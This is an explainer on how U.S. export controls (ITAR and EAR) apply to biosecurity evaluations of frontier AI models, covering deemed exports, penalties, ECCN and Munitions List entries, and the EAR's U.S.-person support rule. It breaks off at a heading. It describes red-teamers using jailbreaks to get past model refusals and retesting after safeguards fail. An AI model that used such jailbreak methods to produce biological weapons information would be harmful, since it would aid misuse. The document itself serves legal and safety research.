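# How U.S. Export Controls (ITAR and EAR) Apply to Biosecurity Testing of Frontier AI Models

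## What is biosecurity testing of an AI model, and why does export law reach it?

Biosecurity testing of an AI model is a structured attempt to find out whether the model could help someone acquire, make or use a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests themselves and also bring in outsiders. The work became more urgent between June and August 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, 2025).

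Testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge tends to produce documents that contain some of that knowledge. Some of this material can fall under U.S. export controls, the federal rules on which goods and information may be sent abroad or shared with foreigners. An American tester may then need a government license before showing a document to a foreign colleague, even in the same office.

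### One test from start to finish

Before testing a model that is nearly ready for release, a developer has to decide which results would be worrying. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the safety frameworks of six member firms and finds that they use nearly the same criterion. Each considers whether the model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources open to them. Testers call this added ability uplift. The firms measure it from different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. The firms also had not agreed how much uplift is "significant". Because one evaluation is unlikely to show whether a model meets the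 criterion, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to draw on several, so testing a single model can generate a good deal of material.

Biology experts write that material with specialists in adversarial testing (red-teamers). It includes short-answer questions about biological weapons and multistep tasks in which the model has to work through the stages of acquiring such a weapon or engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The experts also need reference answers and marking guides, which can be more sensitive than the questions because a reference answer has to be correct.

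The model then answers, which may take little human effort on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). Red-teamers work more slowly. They hold long conversations with the model, rephrase requests that it refuses, try "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) and record how easily each one works. An uplift study adds ordinary participants, often assigned at random to two groups. Researchers give one group the model and the other only other resources, such as internet search, then compare how well the groups perform. The participants who use the model also read its answers.

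The newest tests produce more than chat transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses the use of specialized biological software by AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks. An agent and the software together may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers examine each separately. Testing them together would also produce design files and activity logs.

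Graders then score the answers. A score alone is harmless enough, but graders also write comments, and a comment explaining why a procedure would fail in the laboratory may include the fix. The evaluation team then writes its report, usually in more than one version. Because publishing everything could help an attacker, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure, separating what developers should tell the public from what they should share more narrowly.

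If the results are worrying, the developer builds safeguards. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual methods. Developers collect examples of dangerous requests, pair them with the refusals they want, and train the model to imitate those refusals. They train classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a prompt or an answer contains harmful material. They also filter hazardous documents out of future models' training data and monitor accounts for repeated probing. Written rules about permitted and forbidden content can guide a classifier's training, but engineers still need examples to train and test it. The safeguards team may therefore hold a concentrated collection of the material it wants the model to withhold. Jailbreaks can bypass refusal training, and further training can undo it, so the testers try the model again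 with the safeguards on.

Each step leaves its own material behind, typically in the hands of different people:

| Step | Material | People who typically handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Questions, prompts, task designs, reference answers, marking guides | Biologists and red-teamers on the developer's staff, contractors, academics |
| Running it | Transcripts, working jailbreaks, activity logs, files from biological software | Red-teamers, engineers, study participants, government testers |
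| Grading | Scores, comments, corrections | Staff scientists, outside experts |
| Reporting | Full internal report, shorter versions for partners and the public | Managers, outside evaluators, government institutes |
| Building safeguards | Labeled examples, classifier data, filter lists, monitoring rules | Safety engineers, data-labeling contractors |
| Testing again | New transcripts, records of safeguards that failed | The original testers or a fresh team |

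These people often work for different employers, and sometimes in different countries. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the major developers use outside evaluators, including Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A team working entirely in California may still include a Canadian red-teamer or a German virologist.

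### Two sets of rules

Two sets of federal regulations can apply to the material. The first, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers "dual-use" goods, software and information, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on August 13, 2018, as part of a defense bill (BIS, 2024). BIS also keeps the Commerce Control List, which assigns each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) based on the kind of item and its technical characteristics (Torres Trade Law, *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021*). A listed item may need an export license.

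The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the military counterpart to the EAR. They implement the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). The ITAR control items on the U.S. Munitions List. Most of the list concerns weapons and military equipment, but Category XIV covers toxicological agents, including biological ones.

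Both regimes apply to know-how as well as to objects. The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The ITAR control "technical data", meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defense article. Bloomfield and colleagues give non-public information about producing Nipah virus or the toxin ricin as an example of technology, and information about agents designed or modified for military purposes as an example of technical data. Information already available to the public, such as a question copied from an open textbook, generally falls outside both regimes. Confidential test results usually do not qualify for this exclusion.

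These rules apply to AI tests because their coverage depends on what a piece of information would enable someone to do. Congress and the agencies wrote them with factories, laboratories and arms makers in mind, and the definitions above do not mention AI. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it does not matter who or what produced the information, because a missile guidance schematic poses the same proliferation risk in a chat window as in a leaked document. On that reading, a transcript can contain controlled technology even though no human wrote it. Whether a particular prompt, answer, report or safeguard dataset contains it depends on the content and the relevant list entry.

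### How a conversation becomes an export

Under both the ITAR and the EAR, an export can be an email, a phone call or a glance at a screen, as well as a physical shipment.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American citizen in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts that include controlled biological information with a Canadian. Suppose he is in the United States on a work visa, which makes him a "foreign person". If she shows him the prompts on her laptop or reads them aloud, she makes a "release", the legal term for revealing controlled information to someone by showing it, telling it or giving access that discloses it. A release to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", and the law treats it as though she had sent the prompts to Canada. Emailing them to a contractor in London would be an export in the ordinary sense.

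If the Canadian colleague held a green card, he would be a "U.S. person", and showing him the prompts in that office would not be an export. The term broadly covers citizens, permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as refugees and people with asylum, and organizations established in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person, regardless of how long they have worked for the company or what confidentiality agreement they have signed.

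An export does not always require a license. Much EAR-controlled biological technology can be transferred to a Canadian without one, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological items. If the same prompts contained ITAR technical data, the American tester would almost certainly need State Department approval first. Before turning the laptop around, the tester therefore has to know what the document contains, which list covers it and where the reader comes from.

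### Penalties, and liability without intent

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and, if an individual, imprisoned for up to 20 years, or both, according to the U.S. Code's section on *Penalties*. The maximum civil fine per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 as of August 2026, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

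The ITAR fines are larger. The Department of State (2025) set the civil maximum at $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. According to Stony Brook University's summary for its researchers, the criminal maximum for willful violations is $1 million and 20 years' imprisonment per violation.

These civil penalty amounts date from January 2025 and still apply in December 2026. Agencies normally raise them every January, but the late-2025 government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data the formula requires. White House budget director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists both Commerce's export-control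 penalties and State's ITAR penalties among those the annual adjustments cover.

A transcript shared between colleagues has no price, so the fixed sum would probably be the maximum penalty in most testing cases. More importantly, that maximum applies to "each violation". If a tester shares three controlled documents with four foreign colleagues, an agency might count well more than one violation.

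For a laboratory acting in good faith, intent matters more than the size of the penalties. The criminal provision of the Export Control Reform Act applies to a person who acts "willfully", while the civil provision authorizes a fine for each violation and does not contain that word. The ITAR have the same structure. Their part on *Violations and Penalties* makes it unlawful to export technical data without a required license, but requires willfulness only for criminal penalties. Lawyers call civil liability of this kind strict liability. A researcher who honestly believed that a document was harmless, or that a colleague was a permanent resident, would therefore have a good defense to criminal charges but a much weaker one to civil penalties.

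Strict liability doesn't cover every violation, because some are defined by a state of mind, such as intent to evade the rules. The two regimes also treat people who allow a violation but don't commit it themselves differently. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act under the EAR and doesn't mention state of mind, while the equivalent ITAR clause applies only to someone who acts "knowingly or willfully". A manager who approves sharing a report is therefore more exposed under the EAR, at least going by the text.

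Intent also matters when officials set the amount of a fine. Commerce may weigh how culpable the violator was and whether it disclosed the violation and cooperated. State may treat a voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor if the company gives notice promptly and supplies the full details within 60 days or gets an extension. In addition to fines, Commerce can revoke licenses or bar a company from exporting controlled items, and State can debar it from ITAR business, generally for three years.

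Actual settlements can fall far below the maximum. Torres Trade Law describes a 2021 case in which BIS fined SP Industries, a maker of laboratory equipment, $80,000 for four violations. A second case is closer to the situation of an AI company with an international staff. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *$3 Million Penalty, Remedial Actions Required for Export Violations* that a U.S. manufacturer settled 24 violations of the arms export rules for $3 million. It had made unauthorized exports of tooling and wax patterns for casting gas-turbine blades to its own employees, who came from six countries including Mexico and Peru. At today's ceiling, 24 violations could cost about $30.5 million. The company had disclosed all the violations itself, and the State Department agreed to suspend $1 million of the penalty for spending on compliance.

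### A month for a license, weeks for a test

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that export licensing is too slow for biosecurity testing. They wrote that authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks, and that many of the world's leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. One round of testing might need several authorizations, for different people and from two agencies with different criteria. A developer could then delay its release, restrict the work to U.S. persons and accept a weaker test, or proceed anyway and risk a violation. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some firms will quietly test less.

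This argument comes from lawyers who know the system and want it changed. Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department attorneys at the Law Reform Institute. They do not cite a measured delay, an evaluation that a company postponed or cut short, or an enforcement action over an AI test. Their main supporting evidence is an October 2025 filing in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for relief. The filing shows that a leading developer considers the problem real, though OpenAI would also benefit from looser rules. To show that foreign experts matter, they cite a paper in *Science* on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, with co-authors at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The paper is a fair illustration, but it doesn't establish what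 share of evaluators are foreign persons. The turbine-blade settlement shows that the State Department does penalize exports to a company's own workforce, but it isn't evidence of how long a license takes.

By the paper's own account, licensing also eases the conflict somewhat, because both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A developer that knows who its evaluators will be could apply well before a model is ready and wait only once. The hard case is when a model does something unexpected in the second week of a three-week test and the team needs a specialist nobody thought to name.

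## When do the Export Administration Regulations control information about pathogens?

The EAR usually control information about a pathogen only if the pathogen itself is on the Commerce Control List. BIS lists organisms, toxins and genetic material there, and separate entries cover the information needed to develop, produce or dispose of them. A test document about an unlisted virus usually needs no license, even if its contents are alarming. The EAR also restrict certain conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whether or not the list covers the information involved.

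### The listed agents

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* sets out what the parts of an ECCN mean. The first digit gives the category (1 is materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins), and the letter gives the kind of item (C for materials, E for technology). ECCN 1C351 therefore lists physical materials, while 1E001 controls information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), a rule effective December 23, 2024, prints the main biological entry, 1C351, in full. The entry lists 58 viruses or groups of viruses, 22 kinds of bacteria, 22 toxins or families of toxins, and two fungi. It expressly identifies all but the fungi as coming from the Australia Group's common list. The Bureau adds one tick-borne virus that appears on U.S. laboratory-security lists but not on the Group's. The entry includes the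 Ebola and Nipah viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and ricin. Plant pathogens have a separate entry, 1C354. The version in the Bureau's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) lists 20 organisms, including wheat rusts and rice blast.

ECCN 1C351 covers pathogens isolated as live cultures and isolated or extracted preparations of toxins, in any quantity or strength. A weakened strain stays on the list even if the health and agriculture departments have exempted it from their own rules. The main exclusion is for vaccines, which have lighter controls under ECCN 1C991.

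Genes have their own entry, ECCN 1C353, which covers genetic elements, such as plasmids and whole genomes, and genetically modified organisms that contain them. It includes genetic elements synthesized from scratch. For a listed virus, any gene specific to that virus is enough for the entry to apply. For a listed bacterium or fungus, the gene must also pose a significant hazard to health or be able to "endow or enhance pathogenicity". Under BIS's definition, a gene meets that second test if inserting it is likely to make the recipient organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death, for instance because the organism spreads more easily. A gene sequence typed into a prompt isn't itself a plasmid or a genome, so a tester would look to the entries on information.

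### From the organism to the information

ECCN 1E001 covers "technology" for the development or production of many Category 1 items, including everything in 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354. ECCN 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. Both entries refer to the listed items by number instead of describing them, so a change to the list also changes the controls on information. For example, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added 24 precursor chemicals to a neighboring entry, it did not need to amend 1E001 or 1E351.

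When BIS changes the list, it also changes which information is controlled. Until December 2024, BIS classed neosaxitoxin, a shellfish poison, as EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list. BIS then listed the toxin, and information required to produce it came under 1E001 the same day. The same rule narrowed the entry for botulinum toxins to botulinum neurotoxins, so 1E001 no longer covers information about the other botulinum toxins. The rule also renumbered part of the list, moving ricin and saxitoxin, which have the strictest controls, from paragraphs d.14 and d.15 of 1C351 to d.15 and d.16. A compliance checklist that still uses the old numbers would now cover palytoxin and ricin but miss saxitoxin.

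The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's export-control office, reproduces the full definition of "technology" in *Technology Definitions*. The definition covers information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings, formulae, tables and plans.

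The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the two activities in 1E001, "development" and "production", in manufacturing terms, so virologists have to interpret them for their own work. "Development" covers all stages before serial production, including design research, design concepts, prototypes and pilot production. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. Designing or altering an organism looks like development, while growing, harvesting and purifying it look like production. A method of checking whether a batch has come out right could also count as production, because the definition includes quality assurance.

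The General Technology Note connects these definitions to the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the EAR control technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, "according to the provisions in each Category". An entry may therefore cover only some of those activities. ECCN 1E001, for example, covers technology for development and production but not use.

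The Note also keeps required technology under control when it is used for a less sensitive product. Suppose a method peculiar to growing a listed virus is also a step in making a vaccine. ECCN 1E001 doesn't cover vaccine technology as such, but the method would stay under control because it is still required for the virus. A company that works on countermeasures therefore can't assume that its information is free to share.

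The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), a letter answering an exporter's question, confirms that the "required" test applies even to entries that don't mention it. The letter doesn't discuss biology and quotes an older definition of technology, but the test applies to pathogens regardless because the headings of 1E001 and 1E351 both cite the General Technology Note.

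### Working through a document

A document falls under 1E001 or 1E351 only if the agent is listed, the information concerns the agent's development, production or disposal, and the information is "required" for that purpose.

Suppose a test involving Nipah virus produces a confidential four-page file. Page one describes the symptoms and past outbreaks. Nipah is listed, but this information isn't used to develop or produce the virus, so the page falls outside the entries. Page two gives general advice on keeping cell cultures sterile. The advice helps with production, but it applies to any virus, so it probably isn't "required" for Nipah. Page three corrects a mistake in a step peculiar to producing Nipah, and 1E001 very likely covers it. Page four corrects a similar mistake for a harmless virus that the testers used as a stand-in. The stand-in isn't listed, so this page also falls outside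 the entries, unless the correction also supplies information peculiar to producing Nipah.

If only page three of a four-page file contains controlled information, a tester who emails the whole file to a foreign colleague has still exported that information.

Brockmann and Héau (2025) note that classifying physical goods usually means comparing their specifications with the parameters on a list, but that it is often particularly difficult to decide whether controls apply to technology. Their paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, covers export authorities in general. Under the EAR, much of the difficulty with information about pathogens comes from the word "required".

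### Why "required" fits an organism badly

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding an item's controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. Its definitions give the example of a product that the Commerce Control List controls if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer using methods A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer also needs A, B and C to build the product.

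The entry for avian influenza viruses works almost like this. BIS lists them only if they are highly pathogenic, and one measure is whether a strain kills at least 75% of young chickens infected with it in a laboratory test. In principle, an expert could say which information would take a strain past that threshold. Nearly every other agent, including Nipah virus, is listed by name, with no such threshold.

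BIS has partly dealt with this in a note to the definition. Where an entry gives no technical parameters, an item's characteristics and functions are those in its ordinary dictionary definition. The note's example is an entry for military aircraft that sets no speed or payload. The controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is for military use, so any information peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is "required". By analogy, the controlled characteristic of Nipah virus is that it is Nipah virus, and the "required" information is whatever is peculiar to producing that virus.

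That rules out the broadest reading, under which everything needed to produce a listed virus would be "required", because methods A, B and C were needed but not "required". It leaves open how peculiar the information must be to a listed virus. Many laboratory techniques work on a whole family of viruses, some listed and some not. The definition allows different products to share "required" technology, so a technique can still be controlled even if it also works on an unlisted relative. But if it works equally well on 50 relatives, it is hard to call it peculiarly responsible for any one of them.

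BIS's proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, included "peculiarly responsible" among the terms to define, but the final rule of the same title does not include it in the corresponding list. Exporters therefore have to rely on the megahertz and aircraft examples and their own judgment.

In 2012, the Dutch government read similar European rules broadly and decided that researchers needed a license to publish work on genetically modified H5N1 influenza in *Science*, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a forum post by a lawyer. That decision doesn't bind BIS, but it shows that an export authority can treat a scientific manuscript about an altered organism as controlled technology.

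A model's score on a biosecurity test is also a poor guide to whether the transcripts need a license, because the score doesn't measure whether information is "required". A beginner may get the most uplift from patient coaching in ordinary laboratory technique, which 1E001 doesn't control if "required" has its narrow meaning. 1E001 does control a specialist detail that the same beginner couldn't use.

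### What the information entries cover, stage by stage

The table lists, in order, the stages of a would-be attacker's work that testers commonly examine. It covers only cases where the agent is listed, the information isn't public and the ITAR don't apply.

| Stage | Do 1E001 or 1E351 cover the information? |
|---|---|
| Choosing an agent and planning | Generally no. Comparing agents is neither development nor production. |
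| Buying or stealing a sample | Generally no, for the same reason. |
| Building the agent or its genes from synthetic DNA | Yes, if the information is peculiar to the listed agent or gene. |
| Modifying the agent | Probably yes, as development. |
| Growing and purifying it | Yes for steps peculiar to the agent, no for general technique. |
| Drying or stabilizing it | Unclear. This may be a stage of production, but many methods are general. |
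| Spreading it | Generally no. This is use, which 1E001 leaves out. |
| Destroying what is left | Yes, under 1E351, if the method is peculiar to the agent. |

The entries thus cover the middle of the pathway best and both ends poorly. For example, 1E001 probably wouldn't cover a model's answer about evading DNA suppliers' order checks, even though that answer could be among the most worrying in a test. An answer on how to destroy a culture safely, however, might need a license.

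BIS also controls equipment for handling biological materials under entry 2B352, including fermenters of 20 liters or more and, since December 2024, certain automated peptide synthesizers. The related technology entries cover the use of that equipment as well as its development and production. BIS also controls some DNA synthesizer software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. These entries could apply to a test in which an AI agent operates laboratory equipment or specialized biological software, even if the test involves no listed pathogen.

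The EAR are inconsistent about whether technology for developing listed pathogens needs a license. Section 742.2, which sets out the license requirements for chemical and biological items, refers to technology for the "production and/or disposal" of listed organisms but not their development. The heading of entry 1E001 includes development, and the table of controls beneath it does not distinguish development from production. A lawyer could argue from section 742.2 that pure design information about a pathogen needs no license. Relying on that argument would be risky, because exporters are meant to find the license requirement from the list entry and the country chart, which support requiring a license.

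### The country chart

Whether sharing a covered document requires a license depends on its destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason has a column in the Commerce Country Chart. The exporter finds the destination's row and checks whether the box in that column is marked. In a deemed export, the destination is the foreign colleague's country.

The main reason for controlling pathogen information is "CB" (chemical and biological weapons), which applies at two levels. CB Column 1 requires a license for every destination, including Canada, while CB Column 2 exempts members of the Australia Group. Most of the information in 1E001 and 1E351 about organisms, genes and toxins falls in Column 2. A separate anti-terrorism control covers both entries in full and affects a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

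The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved most of this material from Column 1 to Column 2 on December 8, 2023. Before then, an American tester would have needed a license to show page three of the Nipah file to a Canadian. BIS justified the change by saying that every Australia Group member has an effective export control system of its own and that the licenses had become a formality. In 2021 it approved about 1,000 applications to send items under these entries to member countries and denied none. That figure supports the judgment that the risk was low, but it combines physical samples with information, so it doesn't show how many of the applications concerned documents or foreign employees.

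The Australia Group consists of 42 states and the European Union. Its members include the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and India, but not China, Israel or Singapore. The members agree on common lists and guidelines, but each makes its own licensing decisions. Brockmann and Héau connect the group's work to states' obligations under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

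An AI company may therefore need a license to share controlled information with some of its employees but not others. It can show a controlled Nipah protocol to a German virologist or an Indian engineer without a BIS license, at least under the CB controls. It needs a license, or an exception such as the one for certain government work, to show the same protocol to a Chinese or Israeli citizen without a green card. If the German virologist returns to Berlin and forwards the protocol to someone in Singapore, that is a reexport, and the chart applies again.

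Ricin and saxitoxin are the exceptions. Information about producing or disposing of either toxin, or its genetic elements, remains in CB Column 1 because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers both toxins. The American tester in Manhattan would therefore need a license to show her Canadian colleague a nonpublic ricin production method that meets the "required" test. These two toxins are worth checking separately in any biosecurity test, particularly as one of Bloomfield and colleagues' examples is a Canadian researcher writing prompts about ricin.

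### Information that isn't on the list

Nonpublic information that no entry on the Commerce Control List covers is normally classified as EAR99. Unlike information that meets the tests for published material or fundamental research, it is still subject to the EAR, but it can generally be exported without a license. The exceptions involve embargoed countries, parties the government has blacklisted, and prohibited end uses.

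Much test material is probably EAR99, including general laboratory coaching, questions about unlisted microbes, and exercises that use a harmless organism. Information about a much more dangerous agent might also be EAR99, because the Commerce list identifies pathogens by name and a truly new one isn't on it. If a model designed an agent with genes from a listed virus, 1C353 could apply to the genes and 1E001 to the information needed to produce them. If the design used nothing from a listed agent, the information could be EAR99 under the Commerce list, although the ITAR might cover it.

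BIS can add an agent to the U.S. list after learning of it, but that takes time. BIS added neosaxitoxin in December 2024, after the Australia Group agreed at its 2023 meeting in Paris to control it. Until BIS lists a new agent, the EAR depend mainly on the rules about conduct.

### Sending anything to a weapons maker

Under Section 744.4, exporters need a license for any item subject to the EAR if they know that someone will use it to make or use a biological weapon. This applies even to items that are not on the Commerce Control List, such as an EAR99 transcript. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls this a "catch-all" control in an analysis of how existing export rules apply to AI. Governments introduced such controls in the early 1990s to cover ordinary goods that could also serve a weapons program.

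"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and a person who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing if the export turns out to be for a weapon. According to CSET, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance requires an exporter to resolve any red flags before going ahead. BIS can also tell a company, orally or in writing, that a planned transfer might involve a prohibited use. The company then needs a license even if the item would not otherwise require one.

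This rule would not normally affect an ordinary test, because the transcripts go to graders, engineers and government evaluators, and the developer knows why they want them. The rule becomes relevant when something about a recipient seems suspicious, such as an unfamiliar subcontractor who wants the complete answers but shows no interest in the scores. No country is exempt, so the rule also covers Canadian and British recipients.

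### Does eliciting an answer "support" a weapon?

Section 744.6 applies to people's activities, even when nothing is exported. A "U.S. person" needs a license to "support" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes facilitating shipments of certain items and performing a contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work.

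"U.S. person" has a wider meaning here than in the deemed-export rules. CSET quotes the definition, which covers U.S. companies, their foreign branches and "any person in the United States". So a German virologist working in San Francisco on a visa is a foreign person under the deemed-export rules when a colleague shows her a controlled document, but a U.S. person under this rule when she writes a prompt. Because the rule restricts the activity and not the information, it applies even if the underlying information is published, open source or entirely foreign, and using only textbook questions does not exempt a test.

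Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rule to a U.S. citizen on an AI safety team who gets a frontier model to describe steps for genetically modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They conclude that she should not be in violation. They argue that testing a system to evaluate it is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and that good-faith work to prevent misuse doesn't "assist or benefit" anyone's weapons production.

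The wording of section 744.6 gives decent support to the conclusion that it does not prohibit properly run biosecurity tests. A person can assist weapons work only if such work exists, and nobody involved in these tests intends to build a weapon. The model's answers go to graders and then to engineers, who use them to make the model refuse. Section 744.6 is also an end-use control, which means it concerns what someone will eventually do with an item or service, and here the eventual use is a safeguard. It would be strange for a rule against proliferation to prohibit checking whether a product contributes to proliferation.

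There is also an argument that the rule covers these tests, since "design" can happen entirely on paper. Bloomfield and colleagues describe multistep tasks at Anthropic that prompt the model to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols. If the model succeeds, an employee has produced, in the course of her job, a document that someone could call a design. The words "may assist" are easy to satisfy. The rule also depends on what a person knows and doesn't mention intent to do harm, so good motives alone aren't a defense.

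The good-faith argument is therefore safest when it rests on the facts of the test: no weapons project, a limited group of readers and a defensive use for the results. The argument weakens if those facts change. A red-teamer who posts a working jailbreak together with the dangerous answer has made both available to people whose purposes she can't know. A contractor who suspects a client wants the protocols themselves, rather than a test of the model, can no longer say there is no weapons project to assist. Synthesizing a dangerous agent to see whether the model's instructions work would raise harder questions, under this rule and several others.

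The two legal analyses also seem to disagree about tests that never leave the country. CSET says that the EAR and the ITAR do not or could not reach activities that occur completely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. If so, section 744.6 would not restrict a domestic test by a team with no foreign members. Bloomfield and colleagues read the rule as covering support for weapons work in the United States as well as abroad, and their example is a U.S. citizen in an ordinary laboratory job. Their reading is closer to the rule, because the prohibition extends to weapons work in any country. CSET's statement comes from a short list of the general limits of export controls and may not have been written with this rule in mind.

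BIS could settle most of this in a page or two. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in December 2025, it had issued no guidance on whether genuine biosecurity evaluations need a license under the U.S.-person rule, and they asked it to confirm explicitly that they do not. Without guidance, a company has to decide for itself whether a model's answer can be a "design", how much control over the transcripts is enough, and whether laboratory work with harmless stand-ins is legally safe. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the prospect of prison will discourage researchers, though only a willful violation is a crime. The more realistic risk is that a cautious legal department will tell the red team to stop before the model gives its most dangerous answer, which the test was meant to find.

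A developer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on its own plans without waiting for general guidance. BIS took more than five months to answer the exporter that asked about the General Technology Note, from October 15, 2013 to March 25, 2014.

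## When does information about pathogens count as arms data under the ITAR?

Information about a natural pathogen is seldom arms data. The ITAR mainly cover information about pathogens or toxins that someone has altered, genetically or physically, in ways that would make them better weapons. Sharing that information with almost any foreign reader requires State Department approval, even if the reader is a Canadian or German colleague who could see most EAR-controlled material without a license.

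### Which agents are on the Munitions List

In the July 2026 eCFR text, paragraph (b) of Category XIV of the U.S. Munitions List (USML) covers biological agents and has two branches.

Paragraph (b)(1) covers genetically modified forms of 12 agents: six bacteria or groups of bacteria, including those that cause anthrax and plague, and six viruses, including those that cause Ebola, smallpox and two livestock diseases. A listed agent counts as a defense article only if it has a genetic change that does not occur in nature and that is known or reasonably expected to increase either its persistence in the open environment or its ability to defeat defenses such as detection, protective equipment, immunity or standard medical treatment.

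Paragraph (b)(2) covers physical preparation and starts from a much longer list: every agent in the Commerce Department's entries 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354. Even without any genetic change, an agent on that list moves to the USML if someone has processed it in one of four ways, such as coating it, that should make it last longer, disperse better or defeat defenses.

Because (b)(2) refers to the Commerce entries by number, it expands whenever BIS adds an agent to them. Neosaxitoxin became covered by (b)(2) in December 2024 without any change to the USML. Paragraph (b)(1) lists its agents by name, so State has to amend it to add one.

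The two branches produce some odd boundaries. Nipah virus is not among the 12 agents, so it would stay under the EAR even if a genetic change helped it escape immunity, but certain physical preparations would bring it under the ITAR. Paragraph (b)(1) also doesn't mention lethality or easier spread between people, so making Ebola virus more contagious wouldn't by itself meet the test, though it would worry many biologists.

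A note to the paragraph excludes strains shown to be weaker than natural ones and unable to cause disease, as well as genetic material that can't produce a working agent. The EAR are stricter about weakened strains, which stay on the Commerce list. When State wrote the current paragraph, a commenter worried that it would cover a harmless laboratory tool that makes one of Ebola's surface proteins. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), the Department of State replied that it would not, unless the tool met the test for enhanced traits. That reply gives some reassurance to testers who use harmless stand-ins.

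The table applies the paragraph to nonpublic information that is peculiar to making each item.

| Item | Likely regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Ebola virus | EAR | Nobody has altered it |
| Ebola virus with a new genetic change expected to defeat a vaccine | ITAR | Meets (b)(1) |
| Ebola virus with a new genetic change expected only to make it more contagious | EAR | Contagiousness is not a (b)(1) trait |
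| Nipah virus with a new genetic change expected to defeat immunity | EAR | Nipah is not among the 12 agents |
| Nipah virus in a listed physical form expected to last longer outdoors | ITAR | Meets (b)(2) |
| Altered anthrax strain shown to be harmless | EAR | The note releases it |
| Entirely new organism | EAR, unless State acts | Neither branch describes it |

The last row would be different for chemistry, because Category XIV has a catch-all for unlisted chemical agents "adapted for use in war" but no equivalent for biological agents. If a model designed a dangerous organism that used nothing from a listed one, State could place it in Category XXI, which holds articles that the rest of the USML doesn't yet describe. Until a State Department official did so, the design would probably be EAR99.

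The rules divide agents this way because natural pathogens have many civilian uses, such as vaccine and diagnostic research. State reserves the USML for articles that give a critical military or intelligence advantage, and for weapons whose function is inherently military. In the 2016 rule, State said that the listed pathogens remain under 1C351 if they lack the enhanced traits, and described pathogens with those traits as "weaponized".

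### "Known" or "reasonably expected"

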